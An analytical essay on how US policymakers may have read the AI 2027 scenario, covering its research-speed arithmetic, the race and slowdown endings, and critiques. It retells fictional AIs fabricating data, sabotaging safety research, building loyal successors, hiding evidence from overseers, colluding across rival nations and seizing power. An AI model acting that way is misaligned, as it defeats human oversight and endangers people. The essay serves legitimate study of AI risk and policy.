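# How policymakers read the 2025 scenarios of automated AI research and takeoff

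## What do the 2025 scenarios say?

A scenario forecast is a detailed story of one possible future, written as a best guess at each step and not as a recommendation. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published one called *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025 (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* describes month by month how AI systems take over AI research, how fast progress then becomes, and how the governments of the United States and China react. Vice President JD Vance said he had read it, and members of Congress soon began to talk publicly about automated AI research and about superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

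Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, when he resigned because he thought the company was putting products ahead of safety. In 2021 he had written a shorter scenario that correctly anticipated American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. His co-authors are the forecaster Eli Lifland; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the team's text to make it engaging. The team also planned prizes worth thousands of dollars for the best alternative scenarios. AI 2027 is the scenario Vance said he had read, so its plot is worth knowing in some detail.

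### The companies and the multiplier

AI 2027 uses a fictional American company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one. Other American companies trail it by three to nine months. The leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is also fictional and is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026.

OpenBrain aims to build AI that is good at AI research, then use it to build the next one. Agent-1 helps human researchers write code. Agent-2, in January 2027, is nearly as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments, but it judges which experiments are worth running only as well as a below-average OpenBrain scientist. Agent-3 arrives in March 2027 and codes better than any person. By September, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each of which does AI research better than any human.

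The research speed multiplier is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than with human researchers alone. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' example, a multiplier of 1.5x means that OpenBrain does in one week what would otherwise take a week and a half. A year of ordinary progress takes one year divided by the multiplier, so at 50x it takes 365 ÷ 50 = 7.3 days.

| Date in the story | System | Multiplier | Time for a year of ordinary progress |
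|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5x | 8 months |
| By January 2027 | Agent-1, latest version | 2x | 6 months |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3x | 4 months |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4x | 3 months |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, in very large teams | 10x | 5 weeks |
| August 2027 | OpenBrain's AIs (DeepCent's: 10x) | 25x | 2 weeks |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50x | 1 week |

The multiplier applies only to algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into performance. AI 2027 attributes only about half of ordinary AI progress to algorithms. The other half comes from using more computing power ("compute"), which keeps growing at its normal pace in the scenario. A multiplier of M therefore speeds up overall progress by a factor of roughly (M + 1) ÷ 2. For Agent-3 in March, a multiplier of 4 gives 2.5, which AI 2027 reports as "roughly 2x". In June, a multiplier of 10 gives 5.5, reported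 as "about 5x". A multiplier of 50 gives about 25, so a year of overall progress takes about two weeks, rather than the one week it would take if all progress sped up 50 times.

The multiplier also doesn't rise in proportion to the amount of AI labor. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at thirty times human speed, but research goes only four times faster. Somebody still has to decide what to try, and experiments need chips and time. AI 2027 includes these delays in the multiplier, so it is a more cautious figure than the head counts suggest.

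Physical limits also cap how far this progress can go. Suppose the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every year under human researchers, and the multiplier then jumps to 100x. The cost now halves every 3.65 days. If human researchers would have reached the physical limits after five to ten more years, the AIs reach them after 18 to 37 days.

AI 2027 uses this arithmetic to forecast takeoff, the period in which AI goes from matching human researchers to far exceeding them. For each step, it estimates how long humans alone would need, then divides that time by the speed-up AI provides at that point. A step that would take humans four years takes about two months at 25x. In the main storyline, OpenBrain therefore goes from a superhuman coder in March 2027 to superintelligence nine months later, in December. AI 2027 is fairly open about how uncertain this forecast is. Its account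 of 2025 and 2026 extends existing trends, but from 2027 AI begins to change those trends. It says the events of that year could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster, which gives a range from ten weeks to five years.

### The theft and the warning signs

In February 2027, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council and the Defense Department, where officials care most about its skill at hacking. Someone suggests nationalizing the company, but the President decides against it on the advice of technology executives. Chinese spies then steal the model's weights, the very large file of numbers that makes up a trained AI system, which gives China the AI too. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' account, the spies use an insider's credentials to get into about 25 servers, copy about 4 percent of the file from each, and finish in under two hours. The United States retaliates with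 cyberattacks, but they do little damage.

The theft keeps China in the race, but by August DeepCent is still two months behind. It holds 10 percent of the world's AI compute, against 20 percent for OpenBrain and 70 percent for all American companies together. The mood in the White House is as grim as in the worst of the Cold War. The administration tightens chip controls, wiretaps OpenBrain's staff and asks the Pentagon for a plan to bomb Chinese datacenters. It also asks a much smaller group of officials what to do if an AI goes rogue, and has diplomats sketch an arms control treaty, though it would rather extend America's lead.

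Meanwhile the AIs are getting harder to check. OpenBrain has a document, the Spec, that sets out the goals and rules its models should follow, but it can't look inside a model to see whether the training worked. Agent-3 sometimes fabricates data. Training makes it do so less often, but the researchers can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. Humans need several days to verify a day of its work.

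In AI 2027, Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals other than those its developers intended. The scenario attributes this to training, which mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. Training also rewards answers that only look honest, because outside a narrow range of checkable questions there is no way to distinguish them from honest ones. Agent-4 therefore ends up focused on succeeding at tasks and advancing AI research, and treats the rules as an obstacle. It plans to design the next model, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4.

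Two kinds of evidence cast suspicion on Agent-4. When Agent-3, which is testing Agent-4, adds random noise to copies of it, the copies get better at some safety research, which would make sense if they had been spending effort on sabotaging that research. Probes that read the model's internal activity, loosely like an EEG on a brain, also keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover where the work gives no reason for them. Each anomaly could be innocent, and the probes do raise false alarms. The safety team still asks to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3, but company leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind.

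This discovery is one of the less certain parts of the forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues say it is very plausible that nobody would have caught such a system. But the story also assumes that by 2027 the AIs reason in streams of numbers that people can't read. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that if the AIs still reasoned mostly in honest English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be more hopeful.

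In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials to run OpenBrain jointly. The committee hears both sides, and at this point readers of the web page choose an ending.

### Two endings

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Quick retraining removes the warning signs but not their cause. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4, and nothing like a robot uprising happens for two and a half years. Agent-5 gives excellent advice, and cabinet members and military leaders talk to it for hours a day. It also keeps the committee from seeing the kind of evidence that would make the committee stop. China's leader, who fears both American power and misalignment, offers unprecedented concessions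 for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees with them.

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' "AI 2027", the AIs on both sides then encourage an arms race and, in 2029, propose a peace deal. Both countries replace their systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which is supposedly built to want the good of both nations but is really a bargain between two misaligned AIs. In mid-2030 it releases biological weapons that kill most of humanity, and drones hunt down the survivors. "AI 2027" gives December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of keeping control. America leads China throughout the race, but this doesn't change the outcome, in which no human holds power.

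In the slowdown ending, the vote is also 6–4, but in favor of slowing down. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory through which Agent-4's copies coordinate and brings in several dozen outside researchers. The researchers question copies in isolation, catch them in contradictory lies, and shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but it reasons in readable English, so people can see what it is doing. Safer-1 speeds up AI research 20x, compared with 70x for Agent-4. The next model, Safer-2, is both readable and aligned.

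By December 2027 DeepCent has caught up, but computing power rescues the American position. The President has already used the Defense Production Act, which gives him powers over private industry, to close the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain, which now holds half the world's AI compute. By February 2028 Safer-3 runs at 200x, against DeepCent's 150x. Offered a compromise with China, the President prefers a strategy labelled "We win, they lose". China can't slow down without falling further behind, so it trusts a hasty fix for its own AI's misalignment. The fix fails, and the Chinese AI betrays its government in secret talks with the American AI. A treaty follows, and the fictional Vice President wins the 2028 election. Around 2030 a bloodless coup brings elections to China, and a world government forms under obvious American control.

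At the end of that branch, the Oversight Committee controls the AIs. By then it consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open whether the committee gives up that power or keeps it for good. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the announcement on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander allows that one could fairly call such an arrangement "technofeudalism", even if the group is too divided to be a crushing dictatorship.

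### What the authors say they were doing

The front page of AI 2027 describes the scenario as "not a recommendation or exhortation" and gives its goal as predictive accuracy. In a note, Kokotajlo and colleagues add that they hope what they depict does not happen. They wrote the scenario by starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and began again, many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments and companies, and on comments from more than a hundred readers.

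That procedure led to the race ending. They wrote the slowdown ending afterwards to show a more hopeful path from roughly the same starting point, and found it harder because they had to steer a bad situation to a good outcome. The two endings therefore don't have equal standing as forecasts. The race ending is what seemed most plausible to them, while the slowdown ending is their best guess at how people might muddle through, on technical assumptions they call optimistic.

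Kokotajlo and colleagues are not entirely neutral between the two endings. In a box just before them, they say they think slowing down is a better choice than racing. They do not endorse many of the other decisions in either branch. They promised policy proposals later, and published them in July 2026 as *AI 2040: Plan A*. There is a separate dispute about whether the plot nudges readers toward racing anyway.

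The title of AI 2027 has led some readers to believe, mistakenly, that experts expect superintelligence in 2027. For Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2027 was the mode, the single most likely year for AI to reach general human ability. Their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not, were somewhat later. The two can differ by years. For example, a forecaster might give 2026 a 10 percent chance, 2027 20 percent, 2028 15 percent and 2029 10 percent, and spread the rest over later decades. Her most likely year would be 2027, but she would see a 70 percent chance that it wouldn't happen by the end of that year, and her median would be 2029. According to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo's own median for the period of rapid self-improvement moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and the team kept the earlier date partly because changing the story would have been annoying. The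 team has since revised its dates more than once.

### Two messages in one story

Commentators have mostly asked whether officials took one of two claims from the scenarios. The loss-of-control warning is that anyone who builds superintelligence hastily, in any country, may lose control of it. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems they depend on. The competition message is that the United States must reach the most advanced AI before China does.

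In AI 2027, technology executives and intelligence agencies insist that there is an arms race and that America has to be first, while the safety team warns of an AI takeover. The warning also applies to China, where DeepCent's AI is misaligned in both endings. In the race ending, the Chinese leader takes the danger more seriously than the American President does.

The two claims are compatible, because the warning is about what may happen to a builder who rushes and the competition message is about who should finish first. Someone who believes both will want America to have a long lead and to spend some of it on safety. That works only if the lead over China is longer than the delay that careful work requires. A one-year lead would leave room for a three-month delay, but in the scenario's October 2027 the lead is two months and the delay is longer, so the committee has to choose between keeping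 the lead and working carefully. The slowdown ending avoids the choice by giving OpenBrain so much extra compute that it can lose its lead and then regain it. A treaty with China would also ease the choice, by removing the pressure to hurry.

The two claims do conflict at a deeper level. The case for beating China assumes that whoever has the best AI controls the future, which is how OpenBrain's leaders reason when they refuse to pause. According to the warning, however, a hasty winner probably loses control of what it has built. Winning in haste is then worth much less, and the more firmly someone believes the warning, the less reason they have to rush. Most people don't follow the argument that far. In the slowdown ending, by the presidential primaries of March 2028, every candidate promises some mixture of beating China and staying safe. Real politicians can make the same promise, and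 listeners can't tell from the wording alone which half they mean.

### How to judge what a reader absorbed

An official who mentions AI 2027 and adds that America has to win the AI race may have taken that view from the story, or may have held it for years. Five questions help to determine which.

A policymaker's plain statement that he read the scenario is decent evidence that he did, but it doesn't show which parts he read. The site offers an audio version and a video, and much of the reasoning is in footnotes and expandable boxes. A person can also reach the end having chosen only one of the two endings. The choice matters because nearly everybody dies in one, while in the other a government under American control settles the solar system.

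An official who can explain why OpenBrain couldn't tell an honest Agent-3 from a skilled liar has understood the warning in AI 2027. Fear of killer robots doesn't show the same understanding, because it could come from films. In the scenario, AIs do research faster than humans can check it, training rewards answers that only look honest, and a misaligned system designs its own successor. The scenario also gives a mechanism for competition. An official might describe how stolen weights and a larger share of compute turn into a lead of some months, or why a lead grows when one side researches at 25x and the other at 10x. Officials can also take away points that belong to neither message, such as lost jobs or the power of a small committee.

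A policymaker's earlier views also matter. The US had controls on AI chip exports well before April 2025, so a lawmaker who supported them that summer may have already held that position. Someone who had been warning about rogue AI since 2023 hadn't changed their mind either. Showing a change of view requires dated statements from before and after, ideally on the same point. Even a real change could have other causes, such as new AI models or conversations with company executives.

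His actions are better evidence than his interviews, though many actions fit both messages. Better security for model weights, for example, keeps them from China and also preserves the lead that careful work would use up. An action is more informative if one message recommends it and the other treats it as a drawback. Examples would be seeking a verified pause with Beijing, or making a leading American company stop using a suspect model while a rival was two months behind. Dropping safety tests to ship a model sooner would suggest that he hadn't taken in the warning.

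The last question is whether the official volunteered the remark or was prompted. An interviewer who asks whether America should pause if China won't has already brought up China, so an answer about China is weak evidence of what the official would have raised himself. The same is true when a witness at a hearing brings up loss of control and the official nods politely. News stories usually quote the answer without the question, so readers need the full transcript to tell.

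## Does AI 2027 itself tell readers to race?

AI 2027 does not literally tell readers to race. Kokotajlo and colleagues state just before the two endings that slowing down is the better choice. Some critics think the plot still teaches readers to race, because so much of what happens depends on how many months the United States is ahead of China.

### From a close rival to a bigger lead

Spelled out as an argument, the lesson would go like this:

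1. China is close behind.
2. Pausing uses up the American lead.
3. Things go well only if the United States has a lead to use up.
4. So the lead has to grow.

AI 2027 clearly supports the first step, since DeepCent is only two months behind when the choice comes. The AI Futures Project's short summary also puts China "only a few months behind" at that point, in the same sentence that mentions the evidence against the AI.

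The second step appears when OpenBrain's leaders hesitate to shelve Agent-4. AI 2027 states in narration, not dialogue, that a one-sided pause "could hand the AI lead to China, and with it, control over the future". This sentence probably reports what the leaders were thinking, since Kokotajlo and colleagues elsewhere mark such reasoning as somebody's opinion, as when the White House has to keep going "in their eyes" or it will lose catastrophically. Without such a marker, a quick reader could easily take the sentence for the authors' own view.

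The third step doesn't quite fit the slowdown ending, where OpenBrain loses its lead and then uses its extra compute to regain it. A reader could still draw a competitive lesson from this, which is to seek an advantage in chips rather than a lead of some months.

But that conclusion doesn't follow. Both endings start from the same two-month lead, and one vote decides between them. In the race ending, America stays ahead of China and nearly everybody dies anyway. A longer lead helps only if the people in charge are willing to use it for safety, and the AI Futures Project notes that the executives and defense officials who decide would lose a lot of power by slowing down. Even with a six-month lead, they might well choose not to slow down at all.

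The argument also assumes that China won't stop, which the story leaves open. China is losing, so it has an obvious interest in an arms control treaty, but its overtures to American diplomats go nowhere. In October 2027 it joins European leaders, India, Israel and Russia in demanding a pause. A country that is behind gives up little by demanding that the leader stop, and the story never shows whether DeepCent would have stopped too. American officials prefer to extend their lead. A reader who finishes AI 2027 convinced that the lead has to grow agrees with those officials, whose reasoning helps cause people's deaths in the race ending.

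### What a pause costs

In the second step, America's lead after a pause is its old lead, minus the months America stops, plus the months China stops. The table below is only an illustration, using an invented lead of three months and, for comparison, the scenario's lead of two months.

| American pause | Chinese pause | Result from a three-month lead | Result from the scenario's two-month lead |
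|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3 months ahead | 2 months ahead |
| 2 months | None | 1 month ahead | Level |
| 4 months | None | 1 month behind | 2 months behind |
| 2 months | 2 months | 3 months ahead | 2 months ahead |
| 4 months | 4 months | 3 months ahead | 2 months ahead |

If America leads by three months, it can take the short pause and stay ahead, but not the long one. If it leads by two, even the short pause uses up the whole lead. But if China stops for the same time, the lead doesn't change, however long the pause lasts. So the dilemma depends almost entirely on what China does and on whether America can tell. Suppose both countries agree to stop for four months, but China secretly works through the first month before inspectors catch it. A three-month lead then shrinks to two. If the inspectors need three months to catch it, the lead is gone.

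Subtraction like this assumes that DeepCent repeats OpenBrain's progress as fast as OpenBrain made it, but DeepCent may be slower. DeepCent's research speed multiplier in August 2027 is 10x, the same as OpenBrain's in June. Over those two months OpenBrain's multiplier rises to 25x. If it averages about 17.5x, OpenBrain makes 35 months' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress in that time, which would take DeepCent three and a half months if it stayed at 10x. On these numbers, a two-month lead might allow a pause of between two and three and a half months. In the slowdown ending, the result is closer to the low end of that range, since DeepCent catches up by December, about two months after the vote, even though OpenBrain never stops research altogether.

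Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the takeoff to go so fast that even a small lead on the calendar becomes a big gap in capabilities. They made this argument in a roundup of reactions published a few weeks after the scenario, in response to a complaint about OpenBrain's lead over other American companies, but it also applies to the two-month lead over DeepCent. At Agent-4's 50x rate, for example, two months equals 100 months of ordinary algorithmic progress, or a little over eight years. Readers who accept this will be much more reluctant to give up the two months, so the forecast of a fast takeoff strengthens the competition message, even though it also makes the loss-of-control warning more urgent.

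### SE Gyges's critique

A critic who writes as SE Gyges has pressed the charge hardest, in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, an exchange that followed the critique *AGI probably not 2027*. The other participant, a commenter called S.K., doesn't speak for the AI Futures Project. Gyges writes that whether or not the scenario is meant as a recommendation, "it is broadly received as one", and that people take from it a lesson about competition with China rather than unsafe AI. Gyges blames the techno-thriller material about the arms race, which "vastly overwhelms, rhetorically, any possibility of focusing on safety", possibly because Scott Alexander rewrote the text to be entertaining.

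Gyges exaggerates in saying that the arms race takes up most of AI 2027. Of the fifteen dated chapters before the branch, two have China in their titles and a third deals with geopolitics. Another is about aligning Agent-3, and the long September chapter is mostly about what is wrong with Agent-4. Still, much of the detailed reasoning about misalignment is in expandable boxes, while the main text covers the theft of Agent-2, the military moves around Taiwan and the plan to attack Chinese datacenters. People who open none of the boxes read something closer to the thriller that Gyges describes.

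There is little evidence for "broadly received". Gyges cites one reader, Vice President Vance, and people disagree about what Vance meant. Kokotajlo and colleagues' roundup discusses about a dozen responses from podcasters, bloggers and forecasters, who argued about tariffs, benchmarks, how well AI could manipulate humans and whether research would hit bottlenecks. As the roundup summarizes them, none took the scenario as a call to race. More than a year later, Axios' *First look* (2026) still described AI 2027 as a report "predicting dire outcomes from AI development". But the team chose which responses to include in the roundup, and they came mostly from people who follow AI closely, unlike most of the politicians Gyges is worried about.

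Gyges has a stronger argument about the choice that the story offers policymakers. If they must choose between pausing and losing to China, Gyges argues, the pause "loses 100 times out of 100", and this is exactly the choice to present if one wanted to inoculate them against regulation. The number is rhetorical and isn't based on a survey or record of votes, and in AI 2027 itself the committee's 6–4 vote can go either way.

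The choice is still badly framed, because it omits the bottom two rows of the table, where both countries stop. In the October meeting, the people who want to continue name only two ways to slow down without losing the lead. The government could sabotage the Chinese project, probably by bombing it, or negotiate a last-minute treaty. Both "seem extreme and unlikely", according to the narration. That may be realistic for October 2027, when the AI does a year of research every week. A politician who read AI 2027 in 2025 had more time, and the story never shows how an American government might have arranged a matching pause earlier.

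### How the story treats China

Gyges also objects that in the story "Chinese AI is always unaligned and only American AI might be aligned", so worrying about safety becomes the same as wanting America to win. This accurately describes the endings.

In *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, S.K. replies that the outcome depends on whether the first superintelligence is aligned, not on who builds it. If a civil war destroyed every American AI company, DeepCent would still automate its research and could still produce its own version of Agent-4. S.K. also describes the reverse case. If China slowed down and aligned its AI while America raced and didn't, America would be in trouble by the story's own logic. This seems right about the mechanism, because training in any country could reward answers that only look honest. But Kokotajlo and colleagues didn't write the reverse case, and most readers won't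 make the effort to construct it from the two endings they did write.

Other critics think the scenario makes China too weak. Philip, who hosts the YouTube channel AI Explained, thought the team had underestimated the chance that China would match or overtake the United States. The writer Max Harms doubted that China would clearly be falling behind, or that it would need to "wake up" to the race. Kokotajlo and colleagues answered that many people shared this skepticism about "our US-beats-China prediction" and that they were working on a post to defend it. Their label is a little surprising, because no human side wins in the ending they consider more plausible.

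If these critics are right, the competitive reading gets weaker. A country with no lead falls behind as soon as it pauses alone, so it must either keep racing or get the other side to stop as well.

Harms had also accused the team of expecting too much good sense from the Trump administration. In the roundup, Kokotajlo and colleagues agreed that the quality of its policies varied wildly, but cited its recent decision to stop letting China have H20s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, as a sign that it could take advice from smart people. They evidently thought that keeping the chips from China was good policy, which fits both messages. Still, a reader looking for the team's approval of measures against China would have found some here.

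### Can a forecast make itself come true?

Countries in an arms race act on what they expect their rivals to do. If American officials read a detailed account of a Chinese sprint toward superintelligence, they have a reason to sprint themselves. Chinese officials see this and draw the same conclusion, so the account starts to come true partly because people believed it. A more vivid story might have a stronger effect.

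Kokotajlo and colleagues anticipated this objection in a footnote, which S.K. quotes in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*. They say that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy, but "We emphatically are not doing this". This addresses their motives, but Gyges's complaint is about effects, which don't depend on intent.

Neither side has much evidence about the forecast's effects. To show that it intensified the race, a critic would need to find a decision that an official made sooner, or on a larger scale, because of it. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, as when engineers predict a flood and the town builds a levee that stops it. AI 2027 forecasts both a race and where it leads, and the first forecast could encourage readers to race while the second frightens them.

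The timing also supports AI 2027's defenders, since calls to race China predate it. Another commenter in the same exchange notes that people who make American policy have been competing with China for more than a decade, and that "we must beat China" is their default response to any new technology. AI companies had encouraged this response. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration. In it, he told the new president that "America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a five-point plan for doing so. AI 2027 came out about ten weeks later.

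So the scenario can't have created the rivalry, but it could have changed what the rivalry was about. The same commenter says that policymakers usually treat AI as a normal technology, one America should lead in, as it should in drones. AI 2027 raises the stakes from a share of an important market to control of the future. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a belief, common among American policymakers and think tanks, that whoever first reaches something like human-level general AI wins, because they will use it for strategic advantage. Officials who already believed that could find plenty in AI 2027 to confirm it, if they paid little attention to who ends up in control.

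### An essay that did argue for a lead

For comparison, the well-known essay *Situational Awareness* openly tells America to stay ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who like Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, published it in June 2024. He thought it plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that millions of copies could then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He warned that Chinese spies could steal the results from badly guarded American companies. He wanted those companies better secured and the big computing clusters built in America or allied democracies, and he expected the government to eventually run the effort.

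Aschenbrenner makes the argument from the start of this section almost step for step, and he endorses its conclusion. He wants America to have a healthy lead partly because he takes misalignment seriously. A country that is two years ahead can use some of that time to get safety right, but a two-month lead is too short for that. He thinks a treaty is fanciful before America has such a lead, because in a close race either side could break out of the agreement and win within months. He therefore wants America to get well ahead first and then offer other countries a deal.

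Anyone who had read Aschenbrenner the year before would have recognized much of the plot of AI 2027, including the automated researchers, the stolen weights and the government stepping in. But he addresses Americans directly and tells them what to do, while Kokotajlo and colleagues give similar reasoning to fictional executives and officials and show it ending badly. They also disagree with him about alignment, which he regarded as difficult but solvable with enough care, so that a lead could be used to make AI safe. In the ending that Kokotajlo and colleagues found most plausible, the lead doesn't help. A reader who remembers the events but forgets who was making the argument can easily miss this difference.

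### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project published its own advice in July 2026 in *AI 2040*, which introduces a new scenario, Plan A, as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios, the delay comes from slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open about their work, and spreading power across more companies and countries.

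The plan centers on a matching pause of the kind in the table, with verification. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo discusses how the United States and China could reach a verified deal to ban runaway AI self-improvement. They would then spend about ten years solving alignment and distributing the technology's power widely, while keeping the process reversible. Change under the plan is still fast by ordinary standards. The economy roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8 percent of Americans do paid work.

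*Introducing Plan A* (2026), on Alexander's blog, also appeals to patriotism, though for a different purpose from Wang's advertisement. It asks what it would take for the arrival of advanced AI to rank with the American Revolution and D-Day among "our country's finest hours". Plan A itself names six authors, and Alexander isn't one of them.

In a working paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution in June 2026, a month before Plan A came out, the historian Niall Ferguson saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between China and the United States (Ferguson 2026). An analysis from the National University of Singapore (NUS) goes further and calls coordinated compliance with a pause "strategically irrational for either party". It points out that nuclear inspection took decades to build and still has gaps, and that states today are much less willing to accept the burdens of AI inspection.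 The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) repeats an older argument that a moratorium would need every government and every computer company to comply.

These objections are about pauses and treaties in general, and some apply to Plan A less than others. A slowdown between two countries doesn't need everyone to comply. AI 2027 estimates that American companies and China will together hold 80 percent of the world's AI compute in August 2027, so a deal between them would cover most of the problem, though the remaining fifth would still be a concern.

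The claim that compliance is irrational holds if the winner gets to control the future, because then each side gains by cheating. If the loss-of-control warning is right, neither side gains anything worth having by cheating. But this deters cheating only if each government believes the warning and is confident that the other does too. Inspections can partly make up for a lack of that confidence if they catch cheating well before the lead runs out, but they can't convince a government that the warning is right.

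Plan A seems to assume that by 2028 political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view that superintelligence is coming and that AI policy is inseparable from relations with China. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts they will. In this reader's experience, politicians treat AI and China as separate issues, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence that Washington already saw AI as a contest with China. The reader's other argument is better. Someone who doesn't believe in superintelligence has no reason to want the deal, while someone who does probably won't leave superintelligence to private companies, so the government may take them over. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *AI 2040*, another reader wondered whom such texts were for, since much of the new one was too "out there" to persuade policymakers.

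Plan A may concede that AI 2027 left its message open, but it doesn't retract the earlier scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues had promised in AI 2027 that their recommendations would be "quite different from what is depicted here". A few weeks later they wrote that the broad outlines of those recommendations shouldn't surprise anyone who had listened to their podcasts. Kokotajlo has also described the government in AI 2027 as incompetent and captured by corporate lobbyists, and promised a version with a competent one.

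Both endings of AI 2027 contain agreements between America and China, but AIs negotiate them after humans have lost control or nearly lost it. Neither ending shows American and Chinese leaders negotiating a slowdown while they still can, which the authors turned out to want. The second scenario, published fifteen months later, does show this. An official who read AI 2027 in the spring of 2025 and wondered what its authors wanted him to do could find one sentence in favor of slowing down, a link to an op-ed, and several podcasts.

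## How did the scenarios reach officials, and did the route change the message?

Officials could come across AI 2027 without opening its website. Podcast hosts and advocacy groups retold the story, wargame designers built on it, and they didn't all keep the same parts. An official who heard mainly about the stolen weights would have got a different story from one who heard mainly about Agent-4.

The team left much of this retelling to others. When a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked who its posts were for, Kokotajlo replied that the top priority was being correct, and the second was explaining the ideas clearly and engagingly to a wide audience. "Targeting specific powerful groups is maybe third priority," he wrote, though the team did talk with people in government and with partisans on both sides. Another reader found this odd, arguing that if the team thought the world might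 change irreversibly within a year or two, it should spend its time on the people who could do something about it. Kokotajlo answered that the team had never been that confident about the dates, and that his skill was forecasting, while others would probably do the advocacy better. He may well be right, but leaving the advocacy to others meant that people outside the team often chose which part of AI 2027 an official heard first.

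### Readers, listeners and viewers

Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues, and 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. These figures don't show how many officials were among them. If one visitor in ten thousand worked for Congress or the White House, that would be about a hundred people, but the real share could easily be ten times higher or lower.

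Neither message clearly comes first on the site itself. The theft happens months before the evidence against Agent-4 appears, but the authors favor slowing down.

The team's interviews reached quite different audiences. Kokotajlo appeared on the *New York Times* technology podcast *Hard Fork* and on the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show, and the *Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him. Team members also gave talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organization in Washington. One YouTube host went through the scenario page by page and declined to give his own opinion. The host of *Doom Debates* called it a masterpiece. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted with some surprise that he worried about near-term AI even more than they did, so his viewers would have heard the loss-of-control warning first.

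The emphasis can shift within a single interview. *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) is a mid-April podcast episode from Lawfare, a publication about national security law. The host, Kevin Frazier, asked for the scenario's best and worst cases. Kokotajlo began with the automation of AI research and the warning signs that the AIs might not be aligned. He mentioned beating China, which happens in both endings, and said the outcome depends on who controls the AI.

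Frazier then summarized the plot himself. He spent most of the summary on China's buildup, the theft (a "great plot twist"), the American cyberattack and OpenBrain's contract with the Defense Department. He didn't mention misalignment in it.

Frazier wasn't hiding anything, since he had just mentioned misaligned AI in a joke and Kokotajlo had already explained both endings. His summary stopped in June, three months before the evidence against Agent-4 appears. Anyone who retells AI 2027 in order and runs out of time will have the same problem. A hurried briefing could therefore easily turn the scenario into a story about competition, even if the person giving it was mostly worried about losing control of AI.

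### Advocacy groups and private briefings

The Center for AI Policy, the Washington advocacy group that Larsen had founded, published a one-page summary, *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* (2025), on the same day as AI 2027. Its opening paragraph describes "a significant potential for catastrophe in just two years". The summary then explains how AI agents get better at AI research until the best human researchers can only watch. By then, the measures meant to control the AI are no longer adequate for its abilities and motivations.

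The word "China" doesn't appear in the Center for AI Policy's summary. Competition comes up mainly near the end, when governments and companies have to decide whether to pause, push ahead "to avoid ceding the lead", or even attack their rivals. But the next paragraph says that once AI does years of research in weeks, small advantages become "an insurmountable lead within a few months". The Center seems to have included this to show how fast events could move. A congressional aide already worried about China could read it as the document's best reason to hurry.

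The summary also leaves out the authors' view that slowing down is the better choice. Its proposals are national security audits of the most advanced AI systems, which the group had already recommended for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, along with data on cyber incidents and research into how AI systems reach their answers. An official could support all of these without choosing between the two messages.

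A week earlier, senators had heard a version of the competition message from Jim Mitre of RAND, a large research organization that often advises the US government. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he had testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as people. Mitre wrote that AGI might give whoever got it first a "decisive wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so effective that the victim couldn't strike back. A senator who talked that summer about the advantage of getting AGI first could have got the idea from Mitre, from AI 2027, or from neither.

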